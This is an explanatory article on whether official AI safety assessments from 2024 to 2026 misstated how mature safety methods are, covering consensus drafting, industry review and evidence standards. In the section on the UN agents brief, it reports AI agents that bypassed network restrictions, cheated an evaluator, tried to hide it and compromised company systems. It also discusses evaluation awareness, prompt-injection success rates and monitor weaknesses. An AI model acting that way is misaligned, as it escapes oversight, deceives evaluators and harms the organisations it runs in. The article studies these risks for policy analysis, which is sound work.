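# Criticism that official AI assessments misstated the maturity of safety methods

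## What the official assessments said and how to tell whether they were wrong

An official AI assessment is a review of the evidence on AI, commissioned by governments or an international body and written by appointed experts. Six appeared between May 2024 and September 2026. Each contains a judgement on safety methods, which are techniques meant to reduce the chance that an AI system causes harm or to detect when it might. These judgements matter because officials considering whether to require a safeguard need to know if it works, and usually cannot test it themselves.

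Some critics argue that consensus drafting and the involvement of AI companies made the assessments' judgements too favourable. Others found the documents too gloomy or too speculative, and a third group holds that the experts measured the wrong thing. The dispute is hard to settle because few of these critics identified a sentence about a particular method and tried to show that it was false.

### The six documents

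Four of the six belong to a series that began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The interim report, Yoshua Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 for the follow-up summit in Seoul. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired a group of 75 experts, which included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The British government supplied most of the secretariat. The group concluded that "no existing techniques currently provide quantitative guarantees" about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks.

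A quantitative guarantee is a demonstrated numerical bound on how often a system will fail. The interim report gives an example from nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. AI developers had no comparable figure. The report also describes existing methods as "insufficient to prove that systems are safe". Both statements are about whether safety can be proved, which leaves open how much the methods help in practice.

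Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, followed in January, shortly before a summit in Paris. The group had grown to 96 experts, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined the nominating bodies. The report's key findings include the line "Risk management techniques are nascent, but progress is possible". The executive summary is slightly more pessimistic, stating that in many cases the best available approaches "still have highly significant limitations".

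In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*. It was a short supplement on technical safeguards and risk management. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led a small writing group, and the government-nominated panel gave only technical feedback. In the foreword, Bengio listed better techniques for training models and monitoring their outputs, then wrote, "While this represents tangible progress, significant gaps remain." He added that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevented harm.

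Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) completed the second full edition in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. More than 100 experts guided the work, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Overall, they concluded that technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations".

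The other two documents come from the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel (2026) published the UN preliminary report in July 2026. Its members wrote in the executive summary, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." They also observed that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so those governments depend on what others tell them about safeguards.

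The panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report* carries a different warning, that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". This compares rates of progress, and safeguards could improve every year and still fall behind, so the warning is compatible with the 2026 report's word "improving". A claim that reliable methods are lacking describes the state of the methods at one moment, and testing it would take different evidence.

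The last document is the UN agents brief of September 2026, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which the same panel released as an advance unedited version. It covers an incident between May and July 2026 involving AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. During cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI, the agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, which it defined as a situation in which people cannot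 reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

The verdicts seem to grow more pessimistic, from missing guarantees in 2024 to an unravelling model in 2026, partly because the subject changed. The four earlier documents cover safeguards of every sort, including those against fraud and weapons misuse, whereas the most pessimistic UN sentences concern control over autonomous agents. The six verdicts are also not independent. Bengio chaired the four reports in the first series and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least four other panel members (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the 2025 report.

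### The main families of method

Developers train a general-purpose model on enormous quantities of data rather than programming it rule by rule. The result can contain trillions of adjustable numbers, and even the people who built the model mostly do not understand how they work. Engineers can often fix a fault in ordinary software by finding the faulty line and rewriting it, but a trained model has no such line, so safety methods have to work without one.

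One group of safety methods trains the model to behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks that draw out harmful behaviour and then train the model to resist them. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, or try to suppress the knowledge after training (unlearning). A basic problem with ratings is that approval is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Bengio et al.'s interim report gives the example of widely used chatbots that sometimes match their stated views to the user's, regardless of the truth.

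A filter is a separate program that screens requests before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user, and blocks what looks harmful. The model itself keeps all its abilities. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a person who runs a private copy can leave the filter out.

Testing before release informs the decision whether to release a model and with what protections, but it doesn't in itself make the model safer. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores; red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail; and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without the model's help. All of these are spot checks, so a red team can show that a model is able to produce some harmful output, but not how often it will do so among real users. Bengio and colleagues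 use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between pre-release test results and what happens in the world. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can widen the gap, because good behaviour in tests may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, or try to trace the computation that leads to an answer, and sometimes use what they find to edit the model. If this worked well, it could reveal a dangerous tendency that behavioural tests had not triggered.

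Once a system is in use, automated monitors can look for unusual inputs, signs of misuse in users' requests, or risky actions by an agent. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes out before answering, to detect bad intentions or errors. A person can also approve each consequential step, although the interim report noted that this is impractical for a chat service with millions of users. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI-generated text or images, help investigators trace content after it has spread.

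Because each of these methods has holes, developers combine them. Engineers call this defence in depth and usually picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in the next. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets through all three, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. The interim report therefore recommended layers that are independent as well as overlapping. Knowing that a product has several layers is of limited use until someone has measured how often they fail on the same attacks.

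### A ladder of maturity

The writers of the assessments mostly grade methods in words such as "nascent", "preliminary", "immature" and "improving". It is difficult to compare such words across documents, or to check them against an experiment. Maturity, meaning how far a method has come from a laboratory demonstration towards protection that holds in use and can be measured, is easier to handle as a ladder with five rungs:

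1. Researchers have shown the method in a laboratory, often on a small model or a simplified task.
2. The method works on standard tests that other groups can repeat.
3. The method holds against an opponent who knows of it and adapts.
4. The method holds in real use, where users are varied and products keep changing.
5. The method comes with a measured failure rate for that use, from which one could derive a bound.

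The adapting opponent is usually a person trying to get round a safeguard, but it may also be the AI system itself. In the press release on its agents brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left open whether present safeguards will work "once agents can understand them and plan around them". A method that nobody has tested against a system with that ability does not qualify for the rung, however well it works against human attackers.

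A method need not pass through the stages of maturity in strict order. A filter may work well for ordinary users for years even though a determined attacker could defeat it in an afternoon. Some failures, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation, may involve no attacker, so the stages that matter are real use and a measured failure rate.

Adversarial training is a useful example because Bengio and colleagues gave numbers in the second update. The numbers cover prompt injection, which they describe as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. AI developers had reported how often such attacks succeeded within ten attempts on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rate fell slightly over that period, but attackers still succeeded about half the time. One crowd-sourced study had collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

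A safeguard that attackers get past half the time within ten tries can still stop about 93 per cent of individual attempts. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals one half when p ≈ 0.067. At that rate, 99.9 per cent of attackers who try a hundred times would succeed. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent, but the example shows how the same safeguard can look good on a test that counts single attempts and poor on one that allows repeated attempts, even when both results are correct.

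By these figures, adversarial training had reached the standard-tests rung by late 2025 but did not hold against an attacker who adapts. How well it worked in real use was unclear, because the second update reported important gaps in the evidence on how safeguards perform outside tests. The one-half figure is a measured failure rate of a sort, but it covers only a particular set of attacks on newly released models and puts no bound on failures in daily use. It also describes whole models, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training and how much from other protections.

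### Four kinds of complaint

Someone who calls an assessment misleading may mean any of four things, and evidence that would settle one complaint may be irrelevant to another.

The simplest criticism is that a statement in an assessment was false. For example, Bengio and his colleagues wrote in the 2025 report that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". A critic could refute this by identifying a method that did reliably prevent such outputs and that the writers could have known about.

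A complaint about emphasis or tone needs a different kind of test, because a document can give a wrong impression without containing a false sentence. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel for the interim report, recorded his concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but he worried that the language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever steps people took, and that this could weaken the document's influence on policymakers. An experiment on a safeguard would not help much to test such a complaint, but one could compare the summary with the chapters behind it or ask readers what they came away believing.

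Other sentences are too vague to test. The claim that safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations" could describe almost any technology, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it. Bengio and colleagues are more definite in the next sentence of their summary, where they write that attacks designed to elicit harmful outputs have become more difficult, but that users can sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. But "sometimes" could mean one attempt in five or one in a million, and a regulator would want to treat those cases very differently.

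Finally, a critic may say that the experts asked the wrong question. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident primarily as a failure of model alignment, when it should have treated it as a failure of corporate and environmental oversight. This objection could be right even if every technical sentence in the UN agents brief were accurate. Measuring safeguards more carefully would not answer it, because the two sides disagree about whether safeguards were the right thing to examine.

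Some critics object that many contributors had to accept a text, and others that AI companies were among the reviewers. Either of these objections to procedure may explain how a misleading sentence got into a document and is a good reason to look for one, but neither shows that the document contains one.

### When later evidence counts against an earlier sentence

Even if a safeguard fails badly a year after an assessment's writers called it promising, the failure alone does not show that they were wrong.

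Official assessments may conflict with evidence that was not available when they were written. The 2025 report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Between that date and publication, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, that were much stronger than those of any earlier system on several difficult benchmarks. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since they were written. The 2026 report likewise uses evidence from before December 2025, so an experiment from the summer of 2026 cannot show that its writers misread the research of 2025.

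The systems may also have changed. A statement made in May 2024 about current models refers to GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and a safeguard that worked on them may fail on a far more capable successor. Many statements about safeguards also describe how often they work. If a filter stops most attacks, some will still succeed, so a newspaper report of one success is to be expected.

Definitions can also change between assessments. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. The UN agents brief, seven months later, defined loss of control without the condition about regaining it. The summer's incident, which ended with the activity stopped, is much closer to loss of control under the UN panel's definition than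 under the earlier one. Applying the newer definition to the February judgment may therefore suggest a mistake that Bengio and colleagues did not make.

The same reasoning applies when a method does better than experts expected. If a method they dismissed in 2024 succeeds in 2026, they may still have described the 2024 evidence correctly.

Later evidence does count in some cases. A new study of an old model can show that a safeguard never worked as its developers believed. An earlier statement that it worked was then false when written, although the writers may have had no way to know. A claim that something is impossible can be refuted at any time. Later events can also test predictions. The 2025 report predicted that increasingly capable agents "will likely present new, significant challenges for risk management", and the incident of summer 2026 supports that prediction.

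With these cautions, a sentence about a safety method can receive one of four verdicts. It held up if the evidence for its date indicates that the method was about as mature as the wording implied. It was too favourable if the method was less mature than that, for example if the writers described protection in real use when only laboratory results existed. It was too harsh if the method was more mature. It is too vague to judge if a careful reader cannot work out how mature the writers meant the method was. Each verdict applies to a single sentence, so one document can receive all four. Each verdict also applies to the date of writing, so a sentence that held up for the models of 2024 may still be a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

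## The argument that consensus drafting softened the findings

Consensus softening means weakening a statement until every contributor can accept it. The argument that it distorted the official AI assessments assumes that many reviewers with different opinions must accept the text, and that the writers weaken any sentence a reviewer objects to. It also assumes that officials then take the weaker sentence as reassurance and rate a safeguard more highly than the experts do.

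The argument fails if reviewers can comment on a sentence but cannot block it, because the sentence can then be published without their agreement. It also fails if writers answer objections with better evidence instead of weaker wording, or if officials read a phrase such as "significant limitations" as a warning.

Few critics have argued in any detail that consensus drafting softened the findings of the AI assessments. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) comes close. It warns that involving policymakers in drafting can dilute the findings, especially where experts have to say how likely future scenarios are. But it was discussing the design of later assessments, and it called the interim report's overview of risks "sober yet prudent". Most of the support for the argument comes from research on climate change.

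### Least drama in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared earlier projections with what happened and concluded that the scientists had more often underestimated changes than exaggerated them, contrary to a frequent accusation by sceptics. In 2001, for example, the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year.

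They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it mainly to the culture of science. Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an unsurprising one. A false alarm also does them more harm than a missed one. In February 1992, for example, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said that it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

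The case closest to the AI dispute concerns the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2007 report estimated how much the ice sheets would add to sea level, but satellites and field teams had recently seen parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models allowed. The IPCC scientists considered using rougher methods, or presenting their figures as a probable lower bound. The final report left out any future acceleration in ice flow and gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the IPCC scientists told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be so, but suspect that least drama affects groups more strongly than individuals, and argue that consensus procedures are "biased to avoid emphasizing dramatic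 outcomes".

Two of them, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, later described a possible mechanism with the philosopher Dale Jamieson in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* (2019). Suppose most scientists think the answer to some question lies between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can agree on 1 to 10, so the group reports that range and leaves out the higher possibility. They add that scientists fear officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a former IPCC lead author and his colleagues suggest that writers may also avoid clear statements because of the critical comments they receive over several rounds of editing.

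The thesis has difficulties, some of which its authors concede. The first IPCC report, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed, and Oreskes and her co-writers say that a demand for consensus does not always make scientists conservative. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, Gavin (2019), a climate scientist who blogs at RealClimate under his first name, called the evidence "weak tea". He thought the ice-sheet and ozone cases showed a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning, and he pointed to researchers who had readily predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice on little physical basis. He added that the thesis is hard to debunk, since reticent scientists will not admit to reticence. A commenter signing as "stefan" replied that such bold predictions are exceptions and that writing by consensus "plausibly" pulls a text towards the lowest common denominator, but neither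 writer offered a measurement.

Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* is also sometimes relevant, although its reviewers were responding to a newspaper article, not to Brysse and colleagues. One reviewer, Alexis Berg of Harvard University, wrote that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

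Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six rounds of IPCC reports and from newspapers. They found that, rather than softening the technical summaries behind them, the IPCC's summaries for policymakers lean towards their more severe end, while staying within the accepted scientific ranges. Governments approve the policymaker summaries by consensus, so this is where one would most expect softening. The finding does not refute Brysse and colleagues, who compared projections with the real climate. Scientists could have been too cautious in the technical chapters, and the people who summarised the chapters could then have chosen the higher figures.

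Even if least drama is a real tendency in climate science, it may have the opposite effect on assessments of safeguards. Brysse and colleagues connect it with the statistician's fear of a Type 1 error, believing in an effect that does not exist. In climate research the effect is usually a hazard, so a cautious scientist issues a milder warning. Research on safeguards usually tests for a protective effect, and a cautious scientist would hesitate to write that a filter works. The same habit that made the sea-level estimates too low could therefore make an AI assessment too harsh on safety methods.

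### Twelve reviewers and a filter

In a hypothetical review of a safety method, twelve reviewers each estimate the probability that a filter stops a skilled attacker. Five say 10 per cent, five say 50 per cent and two say 80 per cent. Each reviewer vetoes any sentence that contradicts their own estimate.

| Proposed sentence | Five who say 10% | Five who say 50% | Two who say 80% | Reviewers in favour |
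|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter rarely stops a skilled attacker. | accept | veto | veto | 5 |
| The filter stops a skilled attacker about half the time. | veto | accept | veto | 5 |
| The filter usually stops a skilled attacker. | veto | veto | accept | 2 |
| The filter stops a skilled attacker no more than half the time. | accept | accept | veto | 10 |
| The filter's effectiveness varies. | accept | accept | accept | 12 |

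The last sentence is the only one that all twelve reviewers accept. Ten of them agree that the filter stops a skilled attacker no more than half the time, which a regulator would want to know, but the other two can keep that out. The sentence that remains is also slightly misleading, because "effectiveness varies" suggests that the filter works better in some conditions than in others, when the reviewers were disagreeing about a single number.

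This loss of information can make readers either too optimistic or too pessimistic. The twelve estimates average about 38 per cent, so an official who reads "effectiveness varies" and guesses 50 per cent will overrate the filter. If five reviewers instead put a better filter at 90 per cent, five at 50 per cent and two at 20 per cent, the average would be about 62 per cent. Consensus drafting would still produce "effectiveness varies", but a guess of 50 per cent would then be too low.

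A group biases its findings when it drops outliers, as in the example of 1 to 10 and 100, where the outliers were the most alarmed scientists. In the table, the outliers are the two reviewers who trust the filter most. If the writers reported only the other ten reviewers' range, 10 to 50 per cent, the filter would look worse than the full set of estimates implies.

Vetoes do not force anyone to be vague, either. All twelve reviewers could accept the sentence "Our estimates ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, and ten of the twelve were 50 per cent or lower", because it is true whoever is right about the filter. Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Jamieson similarly recommend that assessors should not make consensus a goal, and should acknowledge substantive disagreements and explain the reasons for them.

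The third premise depends on how officials would read "effectiveness varies", which is an open question. The evidence is thin even for climate assessments, which governments have used for decades. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* notes that surprisingly little research exists on how well parliamentarians understand the key messages of IPCC summaries. Ireland's panel member, who found the interim report too negative, was worried about discouragement, not false comfort.

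### Who can block a sentence

The first premise is about procedure, on which the climate and AI assessments differ a great deal. IPCC (2024) guidance distinguishes "approval", the process for its summaries for policymakers, from "adoption" and "acceptance". Approval means that representatives of 195 governments go through the summary line by line until they agree, which gives each government something close to a veto. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that this process also makes governments active participants and gives them a sense of owning the content.

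Governments have used that power. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* relays a journalist's account of a recent IPCC negotiation. Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out. But contested findings can also survive. *Changing climate change* recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on cumulative emissions, the basis of the "carbon budget", at the 2013 negotiations. The scientists had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared support for each sentence in the underlying chapter. Delegates eventually approved the passage, after all the others. Carnegie Science reported that a team led by Katharine Mach studied the whole revision process and found that review usually makes the text longer, but might shorten politically sensitive passages.

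Nobody has an equivalent veto over the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, which covered the first report, gives the chair ultimate responsibility and the final say, while the panel of government nominees advises. Pouget and colleagues describe this as "full editorial control" and note that the British government set the rules on its own.

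The arrangement seems to have worked much the same way for the 2026 report. Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, and Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, discussed the drafting in *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), a February episode of the AI Policy Podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Clare said the writers were under contract to Mila, Bengio's research institute, and that the writing team and ultimately Bengio decided the content. According to Casper, the writers did not have to adopt comments from governments or industry, and one prominent AI organisation asked for a change to a paragraph and did not get it. They did have to take account of comments from some of the report's formal advisers.

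So the first premise is false if it means that every reviewer had to agree, but a weaker version may be true. A chair who needs 30 governments to keep supporting a project has reasons to avoid sentences that would anger them. Writers who expect an objection may also soften a sentence before anyone complains, and no veto would be recorded in either case.

The chair's authority also made it easier to print disagreement. Ireland's objection appeared in an annex headed "Differing views" in Bengio's interim report, and the contributors say in the executive summary that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Reviewers who can publish a dissent have less need to contest the main text. The annex is evidence only about May 2024. Bengio followed procedures agreed with the panel for the 2025 edition, but that does not establish that dissenting members had the same outlet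 in 2025 or 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the argument about consensus drafting applies to the United Nations panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, and that the document establishing it did not say how its members should settle their rules of procedure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had earlier proposed notes of dissent and an Advisory Council that would aim for consensus but could approve a report, or amend its language, by a two-thirds majority.

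The choice of voting rule would matter for the filter. A two-thirds rule requires eight of the twelve votes, so "no more than half the time" would pass with ten, but "at least half the time" would fail with seven. A majority rule would let an informative sentence through, and the two reviewers who think the filter is good could record their view in a note.

### Signs of softening in the AI reports

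The most direct test would be to follow a sentence about one safeguard through successive drafts and see which comments led to changes. Nobody appears to have published such a study of the AI assessments.

The interim report can partly stand in for an early draft, since the British procedures treated it as a first version for the writers to build on. In May 2024 they wrote only that quantitative guarantees were missing. By January 2025 a larger group had made the stronger claim that no method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. If adding contributors softened the findings, one would expect the later claim to be weaker. However, this comparison rests on one pair of sentences, and the research had changed in between.

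Another approach is to look for contributors who are blunter under their own names, and Bengio is the obvious candidate. In an interview with the publication Transformer, quoted by the host of the AI Policy Podcast, he said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. This sounds starker than the 2026 report's summary of safeguards but does not contradict it. Five months later the UN panel published nearly the same comparison, so a large group was willing to endorse it.

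The United Nations announced in July 2026 that the co-chairs of its panel had also issued a personal message alongside the preliminary report. They may have done so because they found the joint text too mild or because they wanted to address the public directly, so the message is not much evidence either way.

Casper's remarks on the podcast fit the argument less well. He was more favourable than the summary he had helped to write, so if drafting softened anything here, it may have been the positive findings. He described a rich set of protective techniques for closed models, which only the developer can modify. With enough of them in place, he said, it is very hard, though not impossible, to make such a model do something very harmful without anyone noticing. Clare added that the safeguards section had left him with many reasons for optimism, and that dramatic stories about harm had hidden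 much of the progress.

Casper was much more pessimistic about open-weight models, whose users can remove protections. The summary may be vague simply because one sentence about "safeguards" has to cover both closed models, where he thinks the methods are fairly strong, and open-weight models, where he thinks major problems are unsolved. A single author with no reviewers could easily have written "improving but still show significant limitations". People also speak more loosely in conversation than in print, and neither man said that a reviewer had made him weaken a judgement about a safeguard.

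On the same podcast, Casper said he and Clare had searched the 2026 report for words such as "lacking", "uncertain", "debate" and "unclear", and found 283 instances in about 150 pages of content, or nearly two a page. He offered the count as a measure of how much uncertainty the report deals with, and drew a lesson about humility and precaution. Although the count can look like evidence of softening, it shows that the writers mentioned doubt often, which makes it hard to accuse them of hiding it throughout.

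The count of 283 cannot show that anyone weakened the text. That would require the same count for an earlier draft, or for the research papers the writers were summarising. If the research was uncertain, 283 could be the right number, or too few. The total also mixes doubts about safeguards with doubts about jobs, cyberattacks and the pace of progress.

Climate researchers have been able to measure qualifiers more precisely because each likelihood term in the IPCC's fifth assessment stands for a stated range of probability, whereas "unclear" has no such range. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the qualifiers in the assessment's physical-science volume and found that the average was medium for confidence and either 66–100 per cent or 0–33 per cent for likelihood. They called the tone "remarkably conservative".

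A keyword search may also pick out the wrong sentences. The UN panel's statement that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking" is a firm negative finding, but a search for "lacking" would count it as uncertainty. The 2026 report's line about improving safeguards with significant limitations contains none of the four words Casper listed, so the search would not count it.

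## The argument that industry involvement shaped the findings

AI companies can influence an official assessment by commenting on drafts, by supplying the research it summarises, or through financial and employment ties to its experts. The argument that this influence made the assessments too favourable starts from motive. A developer wants its safeguards to look mature because it sells the product they protect. The argument also requires that companies had a way to change the text and used it in their own favour. There is good evidence that companies had ways to affect the assessments, but very little that they made any sentence about a safety method more favourable.

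### Company comments on drafts

Companies had no formal part in reviewing the interim report of May 2024. In a closing note, Bengio wrote that he and his colleagues had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". He invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition because they had driven most of the recent advances in AI and had published research on reducing its risks, some of which the report cited.

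The exclusion was also incomplete. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group sat on the panel of government nominees that commented on a near-final draft. He represented Japan, and Sony is not a leading developer of general-purpose models, but he did work for a technology company.

By January 2025, companies were reviewing the text. Bengio listed 14 industry reviewers of the first full edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all developers of general-purpose models. The list for the 2026 edition has 18 industry reviewers, now including OpenAI, and 30 civil-society reviewers, although one of these is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. About 70 informal reviewers are listed without their employers, so the list doesn't show how many worked for AI companies.

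On the web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), UK government officials wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". They then credited leaders in industry and civil society with "valuable input" to the review, and said the chair and writers had included feedback where needed. Bengio's foreword implies that companies' comments led to changes, since he thanks industry and civil-society reviewers for feedback that made the report more comprehensive. If a company's comment led to a change, the company influenced the content in the ordinary sense of the word, so the officials' claim is defensible only if "influence" means control.

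Casper said on the AI Policy Podcast that the writers of the 2026 edition could disregard company comments, which fits this narrower meaning. The paragraph that one AI organisation failed to get changed was in Section 1, which covers what AI systems can do, so the episode does not directly concern how the writers described safeguards. Casper did not name the organisation or describe the paragraph, and it is impossible to tell whether the organisation wanted AI to look more capable or less.

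A single refusal also shows little about how often the writers agreed. If companies sent 200 comments and the writers accepted 199, Casper could have told the same story. It would be more useful to know how many comments on safeguards the writers accepted, and how many of those made a safeguard sound better. Even those comments might have improved the text. For example, if a draft said that a company's filter checked only users' requests when it also checked the model's replies, correcting this would make the text more favourable and more accurate.

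Companies became reviewers between May 2024 and January 2025, so the text before and after can be roughly compared. In the interim report's executive summary, Bengio and his colleagues called techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited". Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both do interpretability research, then reviewed the next edition. There, the writers called interpretability techniques "unreliable" and added that they could be misleading and could fail basic checks. They also wrote that users had got round the best safeguards "with relative ease", and that competition could lead developers to work less thoroughly on reducing risks.

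This is weak evidence, because the group of contributors grew and the research progressed during the same eight months. Still, it makes it unlikely that companies could remove criticism whenever they wanted to.

### Company research as evidence

A company can affect an assessment without reading a draft, because the experts can only summarise research that exists. In the interim report, Bengio and his colleagues tried to make this influence visible by putting an asterisk beside work published by an AI company and preprints (papers posted before peer review) with at least half their authors at AI companies. Company papers published at academic conferences could go unmarked. For example, OpenAI's 2022 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback has no asterisk because it came out in conference proceedings, while an Anthropic preprint on the same technique, from the same year, has one.

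For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues extended the asterisk to any paper with more than half its authors at a for-profit AI company. They did not apply the rule consistently, so a count of asterisks is only approximate. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, has no asterisk, although Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs produced it.

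In the section on technical safeguards, from its opening through its discussion of watermarks and metadata, the writers cite 211 different works. Of these, 41 have an asterisk, or 19 per cent. (One of the 41 is the credit for a photograph of a chameleon.) By this measure, companies supplied a substantial minority of the evidence on safeguards. But the share varies a great deal between methods, as the works cited in the section's own summary of safeguards show:

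| Method | Works cited in the summary | Works with an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitors | 5 | 4 |
| Content filters | 3 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 1 |
| Watermarks and metadata | 4 | 1 |
| Monitors of a model's internal computation | 4 | 0 |
| Machine unlearning | 4 | 0 |

The numbers are small, but differences in access probably explain part of the pattern. Anyone with an account can try to trick a chatbot, and anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its protections. Bengio and his colleagues cited 34 works for the 2025 statement that users could get round safeguards with relative ease, and only three of those works have an asterisk. Reading a model's reasoning is harder for outsiders, because a developer can hide the full reasoning of a closed model from its users. Only the developer can experiment with how such a model is trained.

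Companies supplied much of the evidence against chain-of-thought monitoring, even though a method studied mostly by companies might be expected to get a flattering description. Two of the four works with an asterisk support the statement that these monitors can be unreliable. Another supports the warning that a model can learn misleading behaviour if developers train it to produce harmless-looking reasoning. Similarly, in the summary's entry on content filters, the work cited to show that filters are vulnerable to some attacks has an asterisk, and the work cited to show that they are very effective does not.

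In a comparable case, the 2025 edition's main paragraph on the weaknesses of interpretability cites 22 works, six of them marked with an asterisk. One of the six is the only source for the statement that the best interpretability tools had not yet proved useful and reliable for editing a model's behaviour.

Dependence on company research can still distort an assessment in ways that a count of asterisks does not reveal. For example, companies might publish selectively. Suppose five company teams test similar filters and find that they stop 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of attacks, an average of 50 per cent. If the teams publish only results of 50 per cent or better, the published average is 60 per cent. Experts who summarise those papers faithfully will then overrate the filters, even if no company has commented on their draft. If companies mainly published their failures, perhaps to warn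 other developers or to appear candid, experts would underrate the filters instead.

Developers also choose many of the tests. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues said that safeguards had improved, and supported this partly with a graph of developers' own figures on prompt injection, much like those in the second update. The graph draws on a study marked with an asterisk and on Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company describes how it tested the model.

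Nothing suggests that these figures are wrong, and an attacker success rate of about half is unflattering. But the developers measured that rate shortly after each model's release, so it does not show how often attacks on the same models succeeded six months later, after attackers had invented new techniques.

Unpublished data may matter more than anything the companies release. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. Showing that a method works in real use, or measuring how often it fails, requires records of that use, which the developer usually has. If the developer keeps them private, careful experts cannot give the method a high maturity rating, however well it works. Secrecy could therefore make an assessment too harsh as well as too favourable.

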